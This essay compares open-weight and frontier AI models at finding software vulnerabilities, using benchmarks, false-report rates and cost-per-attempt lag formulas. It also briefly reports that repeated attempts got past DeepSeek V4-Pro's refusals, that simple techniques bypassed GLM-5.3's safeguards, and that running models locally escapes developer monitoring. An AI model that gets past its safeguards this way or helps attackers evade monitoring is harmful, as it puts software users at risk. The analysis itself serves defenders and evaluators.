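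Some of this help is also available in a search for unknown bugs. Anyone can list common bug types in a prompt, or run a model on every file and pay for the extra attempts. But which function is faulty isn't known until the bug is found, so a success that depended on showing the model that function is weak evidence of how it would do in a real search.

### The FreeBSD bug in a single function

Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network. The code copies a credential from an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer that already holds 32 bytes. It checks that the credential isn't empty but not that it fits in the remaining 96 bytes.

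Within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, AISLE gave the faulty function to eight small or inexpensive models, and all eight found the bug. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The models came out before the announcement, so the bug is unlikely to have been in their training data. However, AISLE explained in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet, so the models only had to find the missing check.

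The models did much worse on OpenBSD's SACK bug. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it in full, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the function after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b never flagged the fixed version.

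These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag the faulty code as the repaired code. If they had the same error rate on other functions, and one function in a thousand had such a bug, they would make about 670 false reports for each true one. The real figure is probably lower, because the repaired function looks more suspicious than most. Even so, eight correct answers out of eight were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The models couldn't run any code in this test, so no crash check removed the false reports.

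### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the faulty function alone. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files for six of Anthropic's bugs, along with tools for reading the code, and ran each model three times per bug. AISLE used the simple scanner that HoF-Bench's scanner is based on and gave it one file at a time. The table combines some of their results on the FreeBSD bug. It counts every run that identified the right function, including those that first reported something else.

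| Model | Function alone | Whole file, without AISLE's scanner | Whole file, with AISLE's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | not tested |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | not tested | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | not tested | 1 of 3 |

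The task was much harder for most models when they were given the file instead of the function. Opus 4.6 held up best, but in all seven of its successful runs it first reported a different bug. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 never mentioned the right function, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it every time, though only once as its main finding. So even at this level of help, neither model was better on both bugs.

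GPT-5.4 also did better in AISLE's scanner than with Semgrep's plain request to find the vulnerability. If its true success rate had been 25% in both tests, it would have had a less than 2% chance of succeeding three times out of three. Besides the briefing and the rounds of review, the scanner gives the model examples of common memory bugs. This help is all fair, because a searcher could use it on unfamiliar code. The scanner can also list several suspected bugs per file, which makes it more likely to include the real one.

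#### Six bugs with the right file given

By David and Gervais's count, GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of 18 attempts across all six bugs, a Claude model succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025, which suggests a much older model.

No model found the OpenBSD bug in nine attempts, or the FFmpeg bug that involves a video frame with more than 65,000 sections. The models usually settled early on other suspicious code in the same file. GPT-5.5 found one of the other FFmpeg bugs by accident while working on a different task in the same file. The researchers recorded this separately because it was a real rediscovery, but not of the bug the task asked for.

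These results don't show whether extra attempts could make up for Kimi K2's weakness. Its attempts cost about $0.19 each, compared with $3.38 for GPT-5.5, a price ratio of 17. By the break-even rule, Kimi K2 would match GPT-5.5's average success rate for the same money if about 2% of its attempts succeeded. Its 18 failures don't rule that out, since they are consistent with a success rate as high as 15%.

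But Kimi K2 also submitted 21 reports in those 18 attempts, and none described the right bug. At a 2% success rate, someone would have to sort through roughly 60 other reports for each correct one, though a few of those might describe other real bugs. The automated review of these reports relied only on reading the code. A crash check would leave far fewer to sort through.

### Scanning every file

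Someone who doesn't know which file contains the bug can run the model on every file. This takes more attempts, but cheap models make them affordable.

AISLE did this with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. That scan, another of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests with other models cost less than $100 in total, so the FreeBSD scan cost less than 0.3 cents per file. Running Mythos Preview once on every FreeBSD file would cost about $700,000 at the $20 per run it averaged on OpenBSD, so it has to be limited to selected files.

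Suppose a program has N files, one of them faulty. Each scan of a file costs c and produces f false reports on average, and a scan of the faulty file finds the bug with probability p. Finding it takes 1/p passes over the program on average, so the expected totals are

cost = N × c / p, and false reports = N × f / p.

Telling the model which file to read reduces the number of files it must check from N to 1. Without that help, the cost and the number of false reports grow by a factor of N, even if the model is just as good at recognizing the bug.

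GPT-5.4 nano found the FreeBSD bug in two of three scans of the right file. At that rate, finding it by scanning the whole kernel would cost no more than about $150 on average. The false reports are a bigger problem. Hundreds of findings from the FreeBSD scan passed the automated review, and AISLE examined only the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones, with help from coding assistants, so it would have missed any real bug ranked lower.

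The scan found new bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the network code as Anthropic's example. Another is a 26-year-old memory error in the networking code. AISLE sent the security team a test program for it that triggered AddressSanitizer. GPT-5.4 nano could not run code during the scan, so it suggested where to look, and people with stronger tools confirmed the crash.

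### Two unlucky runs and 29 false alarms

The security researcher John McIntosh tested the scanner with open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In *System Over Model, Tested*, he describes scanning the roughly 50 files of FreeBSD's remote-call code, including the one with the bug.

Google's Gemma 4 31B missed the bug at first because it described a length check that the code doesn't contain. When McIntosh scanned the faulty file again, Gemma found the bug in 17 of 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b found the bug in the first scan, but its three reviews disagreed and the scanner discarded the report. In 14 further reviews, the report passed 11 times. Testing each model only once would have led to the conclusion that both lacked the skill, but more attempts were enough to find the bug.

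Repeating the scan would not have removed the false alarms. Gemma's first scan flagged 157 possible bugs, and 30 remained after the review. McIntosh read all 30 and found one real defect, an unrelated bug that could make part of the system wait forever. The other 29 were false reports from about 50 files, a far higher rate than AISLE's hundreds of false reports from 35,000 files. This may be because network code contains more suspicious-looking passages than the rest of the kernel, and Gemma may also be a less careful reviewer than GPT-5.4 nano.

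Such a scan could look successful if nobody checked whether its reports were correct. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* says that a small Qwen model on a laptop produced sets of findings "comparable in size" to those of much larger models. Judged by the number of findings, Gemma's 30 surviving reports would count in its favor, even though only one was correct.

McIntosh then added a filter in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach the suspected code and control the length. This cut the 30 reports to five, which still needed checking by hand. When he separately gave the filter a correct report of the FreeBSD bug, it kept the report in all five runs. All his experiments cost about $12, so the main burden was his own reading time.

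### Bugs spread over several files

Scanning one file at a time works badly when the danger comes from how two files interact. In David and Gervais' test, all nine attempts to find the Linux bug failed, although the models were given the right file and it was the shortest in the test, at 518 lines. The mistake in that file is harmful only because of how other code interprets certain settings.

Scanning combinations of files would be too expensive. FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files form more than 600 million pairs, and reading every pair at AISLE's price per file would cost up to $3.5 million. It would also produce many more false reports. Harnesses can avoid most of this by letting the model follow connections through the code, but then finding the bug depends on where the model chooses to look.

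AISLE acknowledges that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities its full system had found, and expects the scanner to miss many complex logic errors.

Joe Cooper's benchmark *Will It Mythos?* (2026) gives models more freedom. It uses nine bugs that Mythos Preview found. Cooper believes they all became public after every tested model's training ended. Each model is told which file contains the bug but can read the whole project. It must describe the bug accurately but doesn't have to produce a PoC. Cooper found that bugs involving several files were the hardest.

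Five models each found four of the nine bugs, according to a Hacker News discussion of *Will It Mythos?*. They were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two cheaper Chinese models, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4. The tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because each had only one run per bug, and four successes in nine are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

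Cooper argues that naming the file is not a hint, because auditors normally check every file. That is reasonable for judging whether a model can recognize a bug, but it leaves out the cost of checking all the harmless files and the false reports those checks produce. Cooper also kept only bugs that Claude Opus could explain when pointed directly at them, so the set excludes any that only Mythos Preview could explain.

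A version of Gemma 4 got extra attempts because its server kept crashing, and in one of them it found a bug that only Opus had found before. The extra attempts make Gemma's score hard to compare with the others, but this result suggests that a single run understates what a cheap model can do.

### New and unpublished bugs

Finding a new bug is stronger evidence than finding a published one, because neither the model nor the tester can know the answer beforehand. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos reports new bugs found with his open-source harness, IronCurtain. In IronCurtain, one agent directs the search while others read code and build tests, and they share a written log.

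The harness, using the open-weight GLM 5.1, found an 18-year-old error in a widely used software library. The model narrowed the search and wrote a proof of concept, and a sanitizer confirmed the bug. Provos says he did not steer the discovery. Afterwards, he guided the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 in assessing the bug's severity. A later post, *Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU* (2026), describes using GLM 5.2 for every agent in the same harness to find memory errors in QEMU, a program that emulates computers.

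GLM 5.1's low token price saved less money than expected because the model averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Claude. It cost about as much as Sonnet 4.6, which cost $30, while Opus 4.6 cost $150. Provos doesn't report how many investigations found nothing, so readers can't calculate the cost per new bug for any of these models. A smaller Qwen model could not run the harness.

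Provos gave the models more help when he tried to rediscover the SACK bug. He had added the SACK code to OpenBSD himself in 1998, and he pointed the harness at it. Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code but produced no PoC. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it could crash a test machine. This shows what an expert can do with a general-purpose model, but not what that model would find alone.

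McIntosh (2026), in *To the Frontier and Back Again*, describes a search for new bugs in Windows that started with an empty directory and a goal. Claude Opus 4.8 identified its first bug after 76 minutes, including about an hour spent setting up tools, but had not yet built a proof of concept (PoC). McIntosh later tried the same search with open-weight models. GLM found a bug without help, most of the others needed a nudge, and most built a working PoC.

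GLM's success is good evidence that an open-weight model can carry out the whole search. It is weaker evidence of how often such a model would succeed, because McIntosh repeated a search that had already worked. Other researchers had independently found both of his Windows bugs, so the bugs may not have been especially hard to find.

The value of the other models' results depends on what the nudges contained. A program can prompt any model to continue when it stops early. But a suggestion to look again at a particular function is useful only if the person making it knows the function is faulty, and someone searching for an unknown bug would not know that.

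*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tests models on vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team found and never published, which avoids the problem of public answers. To get a perfect score, a model must find and exploit the flaw without help. On ten such tests, GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The large Qwen 3.5 model did badly despite good scores on public benchmarks, which suggests that those scores can exaggerate a model's skill. However, the models were tested on attacking systems such as an online store and a bank, so the results may not predict how well a model finds memory bugs.

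### Separating the model from the harness

When two models run in different harnesses, a difference in their results may come from the models or from the harnesses. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* reports that GLM 5.2 beat Claude at finding flaws that let users reach other people's data, but the two ran in different harnesses. A larger comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, ranked Mythos 15th of 17 by the share of such flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Mythos was available only inside one security harness, and it might have ranked differently in another.

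Galea Curmi and Wilde provide better evidence because they varied the help given to four models while keeping most of the setup the same. The minimal prompt contained only a request for security vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt included instructions for judging severity and avoiding false alarms, along with a list of 27 categories of flaw. A third version added a map of how the program's functions call one another and where outside data enters. The table shows the average number of confirmed security bugs per run.

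| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The study mainly compares the minimal prompt with the version that includes the map, and that version helped weaker models most. But the middle column shows that most of the gain came from changing the prompt, which helped GLM-5.1 find 41 more bugs and GPT-5.5 only 6.5 more. Adding the map then helped Gemma but reduced the other three models' results. The size of GLM-5.1's drop is very uncertain, because it found 29 and 55 bugs in its two runs with the map and 81 and 62 without it.

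GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many bugs as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the detailed one. Testing with only the minimal prompt would therefore have made GLM-5.1, the open-weight model, look far less capable than it was. The detailed prompt's list of common flaws was fair help because it doesn't reveal where a particular program is faulty.

Better instructions also raised GLM-5.1's cost from $13 to $71 per run and from $0.44 to $0.99 per bug, while GPT-5.5's cost per bug stayed at $1.25. GPT-5.5 therefore went from costing almost three times as much per bug as GLM-5.1 to about 1.3 times as much. The share of GLM-5.1's reports that failed review or remained unresolved rose from 13% to 28%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 10% to 6.5%.

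The models searched for bugs by reading the code, and a shared process of independent review and PoC tests confirmed new findings afterwards. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not include that process in the cost per bug, so GLM-5.1's $0.99 covers a report that later proved correct but does not cover a PoC.

The main program was also written in TypeScript, where memory bugs are rare. When given the faulty file for each of 21 known bugs in C and C++ programs, GPT-5.5 found 14 and GLM-5.1 found eight with the detailed prompt. The code map raised these totals to 15 and 10. GLM-5.1 was further behind on C and C++ code than on the TypeScript program, even with the same prompt. Part of the remaining gap may come from the agent programs the models ran in, since GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex and GLM-5.1 used a much simpler one.

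## How many months of lag repeated attempts remove

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in security work. It gave every model the same number of attempts, so the estimate is an equal-attempt lag. A defender may care more about the equal-budget lag, which compares models given the same money. Calculating that from the equal-attempt lag requires the price ratio and the speed at which open-weight models improve.

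### Converting one lag into the other

As an invented example, suppose a new frontier model finds a certain bug in 40% of attempts and the best open-weight model finds it in 0.5%. Suppose also that attempts are independent and that the best open-weight success rate doubles every four months.

To match the frontier model's success rate per attempt, the open-weight model's rate has to grow 80-fold, from 0.5% to 40%. That takes 6.3 doublings, or about 25 months. But if a frontier attempt costs 25 times as much, the open-weight model needs a rate of only 2% under the break-even rule. That takes two doublings, which cuts the lag to about eight months.

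In general, if the rate doubles every D months,

lag = D × log₂(rate needed / rate today).

To match a frontier model that has a success rate of p per attempt, a weaker model needs the same rate if both get the same number of attempts. If both get the same budget and each frontier attempt costs R times as much, the weaker model needs a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/R).

| Price ratio | Open-weight rate needed | Lag |
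|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as equal attempts) | 40% | 25 months |
| 4 | 12% | 18 months |
| 25 | 2% | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.5% | almost none |

Each time the price ratio doubles, repeated attempts remove a little less than one more doubling time from the lag, so they remove fewer months when open-weight models improve quickly. At a price ratio of 25, they remove about 17 months in this example, but they would remove only nine if the open-weight rate doubled every two months.

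The price ratio can also fall below one, and the equal-budget lag is then the longer of the two. In the DeepBinary experiment, GLM-5.3 cost more than GPT-6 Sol for the same number of output tokens and found far fewer bugs.

The lag also varies from bug to bug. For example, the frontier model might find an easy bug 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, while the open-weight model finds them 20% and 0.2% of the time. With the same four-month doubling and a price ratio of 25, repeated attempts cut the lag from eight months to zero for the easy bug and from 27 months to nine for the hard one.

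If the open-weight model has no chance of finding a bug, repeated attempts remove none of the lag, because every attempt will fail. The formula fails too, since doubling a rate of zero never makes it positive. Extra attempts help only once there is an open-weight model that can find the bug at least occasionally.

### Why a bigger budget may not shorten the lag

It might seem that someone with more money could shorten the lag further by making more attempts. But the frontier user can buy more attempts too. If a budget pays for k frontier attempts, it pays for R × k open-weight ones, and the two have the same chance of success when

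(1 − p_open)^(R × k) = (1 − p_frontier)^k.

Taking the k-th root of both sides removes k. At $5 per frontier attempt and 20 cents per open-weight attempt, $30 buys six frontier attempts or 150 open-weight ones, and $300 buys 60 or 1,500. The larger budget raises both users' chances, but the open-weight model catches up after eight months with either budget.

An attacker who can't access frontier models has no reason to keep the budgets equal. If an open-weight model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, 102 attempts match one frontier attempt. They cost about $20 instead of $5, which is still cheap. An attacker willing to pay the difference faces no lag on a bug like this.

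The result changes if attempts by the same model tend to succeed or fail together. With an average rate of 2%, the model may then have a good chance on a few bugs and almost none on the rest. The next table uses the Beta-binomial model from the comparison of repeated and mixed models, with a correlation of 0.13 between attempts for both the frontier and the open-weight model. It uses a price ratio of 25 and keeps the other assumptions the same as before.

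| Budget, in frontier attempts per bug | Lag if attempts are independent | Lag if attempts are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 60 | 8 months | 21 months |

When attempts are correlated, a bigger budget makes the lag longer. With 60 attempts per bug, the frontier user finds almost every bug, so to match that, the open-weight user must also find the bugs their model is unusually bad at finding. Repetition still removes about 12 of the 25 months of lag at the smallest budget, but only about four at the largest. Mixing several open-weight models could recover some of the difference.

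### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The most careful public estimate of a frontier model's lead treats exploiting bugs and finding them separately. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index in June and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

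The ahead-of-trend estimate compares Mythos Preview's scores with those that earlier progress would have predicted for that date. This differs from either lag, because open-weight models may catch up sooner or later than the estimate would suggest. Many of the benchmarks count single attempts, so the estimate leaves out anything that repetition could add.

Epoch AI could not quantify Mythos Preview's lead at finding bugs. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, right after Mythos Preview appeared. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, so extra spending may explain some of the rise. An older model might have found many of the same bugs with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos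 Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones.

One of Anthropic's internal tests gives a rough idea of the gap in crashes. Models search open-source programs for a bug and try to exploit it, and a crash counts as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. If every program were equally hard, Opus 4.8 would match Mythos Preview for the same money even if Mythos Preview cost only 1.5 times as much per attempt. A model can therefore be seven months ahead at exploits even when a second attempt by the weaker model would erase its lead at crashes, though Opus 4.8 is itself a strong closed model.

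When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", without giving a number of months (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). By late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic thought this had happened. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, less than five months after the announcement.

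That was faster than the 11 to 14 months that catching up should have taken if open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it. Either the open-weight developers sped up or GLM-5.3 has not quite caught up. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, is consistent with the second explanation.

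### What the published lags measure

AISI reached its four-to-seven-month estimate in two ways. It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared their average success rates. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, and compared how many steps they completed. Barry made a separate estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by placing GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of security benchmarks.

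| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Short tasks |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | Short tasks |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | Simulated network |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months | CAISI's assessment |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch's index |

None of these figures adjusts for price, so they are closer to the lag at an equal number of attempts than to the lag at an equal budget. They also cover much more than finding memory bugs. For example, AISI's short tasks include cryptography and attacks on websites.

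The two figures for GLM-5.3 differ partly because the tests differ, and perhaps also because they count back from different dates. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and six to seven months before that was January or February, when Mythos Preview did not exist yet. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the same result matched the best closed models of six to seven months before late October, which would be March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

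AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up. It warns that this is little evidence of whether they can repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model's reputation is also a poor guide to its security skill. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GLM-5.2 drew praise for matching models like Opus 4.8 as an agent, but on AISI's short security tasks it matched the older Opus 4.6.

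#### Adding prices to the AISI figures

AISI also published the models' costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI used other providers for the open-weight models.

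An open-weight model that matches a frontier model per attempt and costs less is the better value. On the short tasks, the lag at equal budgets is therefore at most four months for GLM-5.2 and five months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and probably shorter. If success rates doubled every four months, as in the invented example, GLM-5.2's lower price would offset up to five months of lag and DeepSeek's up to 22, enough in either case to eliminate the measured lag.

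That conclusion depends heavily on the kind of task. The prices come from tasks that a model always completes successfully, which need no second attempt. On harder tasks, a weaker model may use more tokens or stop early, and its chance of success may be zero.

On the simulated network, a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as one with Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. The open-weight model with the shortest lag at equal attempts may therefore not have the shortest lag at equal budget. An attacker's choice between the two would depend on how often the cheaper one succeeds at all.

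#### A rare success and a possible zero

Kimi K3 had both problems in the same evaluation. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while UK AISI and CAISI had seen the two most reliable closed models complete it in six and seven of ten. At those rates, Kimi K3 would match the closed models for the same money if they cost about nine to 11 times as much per attempt. But one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the required price ratio could be far higher or lower.

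On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%, but its entire score came from partial progress. It did not run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, which is consistent with an average success rate as high as 7%. The rate could also be zero, and then a lower price would make no difference. Irregular had a similar result on FrontierCyber, where Kimi K3 made real progress on hard vulnerability research but had no verified success.

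GLM-5.3 has since done better, completing three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The article reported that this was the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Counting scenarios completed at least once is the right measure for someone who can repeat attempts, as long as readers also know how many attempts it took.

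### Is the defence window closing?

Few people in this debate separate the two lags, and they disagree even about the simpler one. Vercel's chief technology officer regards Kimi K3 as a near-frontier model with no effective safeguards against use in attacks. In Vercel's test of finding flaws in application code, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 and roughly matched Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer, Vercel thought that defenders still had the better tool in GPT-5.6 Sol, but that open-weight models would catch up with Sol at this task even as frontier models continued to improve.

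OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the time left, and argues that stronger models should reach trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on a large scale. OpenAI sells those models, so it has a commercial interest in that argument, but its figures show how much access matters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, carried out 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5%. People without approval would therefore get little use from the frontier model for such requests, whatever its price.

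Lambert, who writes about open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level but is less alarmed. In early autumn he argued that releasing Mythos Preview with open weights in April would have sped up existing problems without causing a disaster, because there was little public evidence of change after more than a month with GLM-5.3. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view but wrote that he was nervous about it.

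The newest evaluations support the view that the strongest models are extending their lead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no route planted for the attacker. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which Vercel had recommended to defenders a few months earlier, never did. In bug finding, OpenAI's newer model found Linux flaws at less than half the July cost per flaw. When frontier models reduce the cost per bug, open-weight models will later have to match that lower cost.

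Both readings can be right because they measure the gap against different standards. Open-weight models can reach last spring's frontier within months while falling further behind the current one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The gap will look small on old tests that every strong model passes and large on new ones that only the latest models pass.

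The level that frontier models reached last spring still matters to defenders, because software that nobody has repaired since then still contains the bugs that a model of that level can find.

### Defenders can repeat attempts too

Suppose a program has 100 bugs like the one in the invented example. Defenders who make six attempts at each with the frontier model find about 95 of them. If they fix those before the open-weight model catches up, an attacker who later spends the same amount has only about five left to find. Defenders have eight months to do this under the equal-budget lag, rather than the 25 they would expect from the equal-attempt lag. Vercel spends tens of thousands of dollars each quarter on a full review of its most important code. It could fit two or three of these reviews into eight months, compared with eight reviews in 25 months.

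Publishing a bug fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page, and the experiments compromised six recent Firefox releases. A published fix shows where the bug is, so the attacker can skip the search, which is the step where a weaker model needs the most attempts. A weaker model's lag in finding bugs therefore doesn't protect users between the publication of a fix and its delivery.

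Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines also escape the developer's monitoring. A thousand attempts on the same program would leave a pattern in a frontier developer's records, and the developer could block the account.

The safeguards trained into these models do little to stop repeated attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

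### What evaluators should report

An evaluator could measure the equal-budget lag directly, but published results rarely contain enough detail. The tests in Epoch's index mostly use pass@1, but one uses pass@8, another pass@12 and a third pass@16. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would score 5%, 34%, 46% and 56% on these four measures. A reader also can't tell from a single score whether the model has some chance of solving every task or always solves the same few.

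The most useful addition would be the number of attempts and successes for each task. Readers could then calculate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts, and see which tasks the model never solved. AISI already makes five attempts per short task, so publishing the counts would take little extra work. Tasks with no successes should get extra attempts, as Kazdan and colleagues recommend.

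Evaluators should also publish the cost of every attempt, including failures, and the cost of checking the results. Readers could then plot the share of bugs found against the money spent, with one curve per model. The equal-budget lag is the time from the frontier model's release until an open-weight model first matches the share of bugs the frontier model found at release for the same money. If the lag is the same at $10, $100 and $1,000 per bug, attempts behave as if they were independent. A lag that grows with the budget suggests that attempts are correlated or that the open-weight model can't find some of the bugs.

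Until someone publishes such curves, CAISI's scale of overall security ability offers a rough conversion. A gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so when success rates are low, a price ratio of four is worth about 240 points and a ratio of 25 about 560. Dividing these figures by the number of points that open-weight models gain per month gives the months of lag that repetition removes. But the scale assumes that every model has some chance on every task, so the conversion will be too generous for tasks a model cannot solve. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 also rests on ExploitBench alone, and a lag in finding bugs should be measured with tests that require models to find them.
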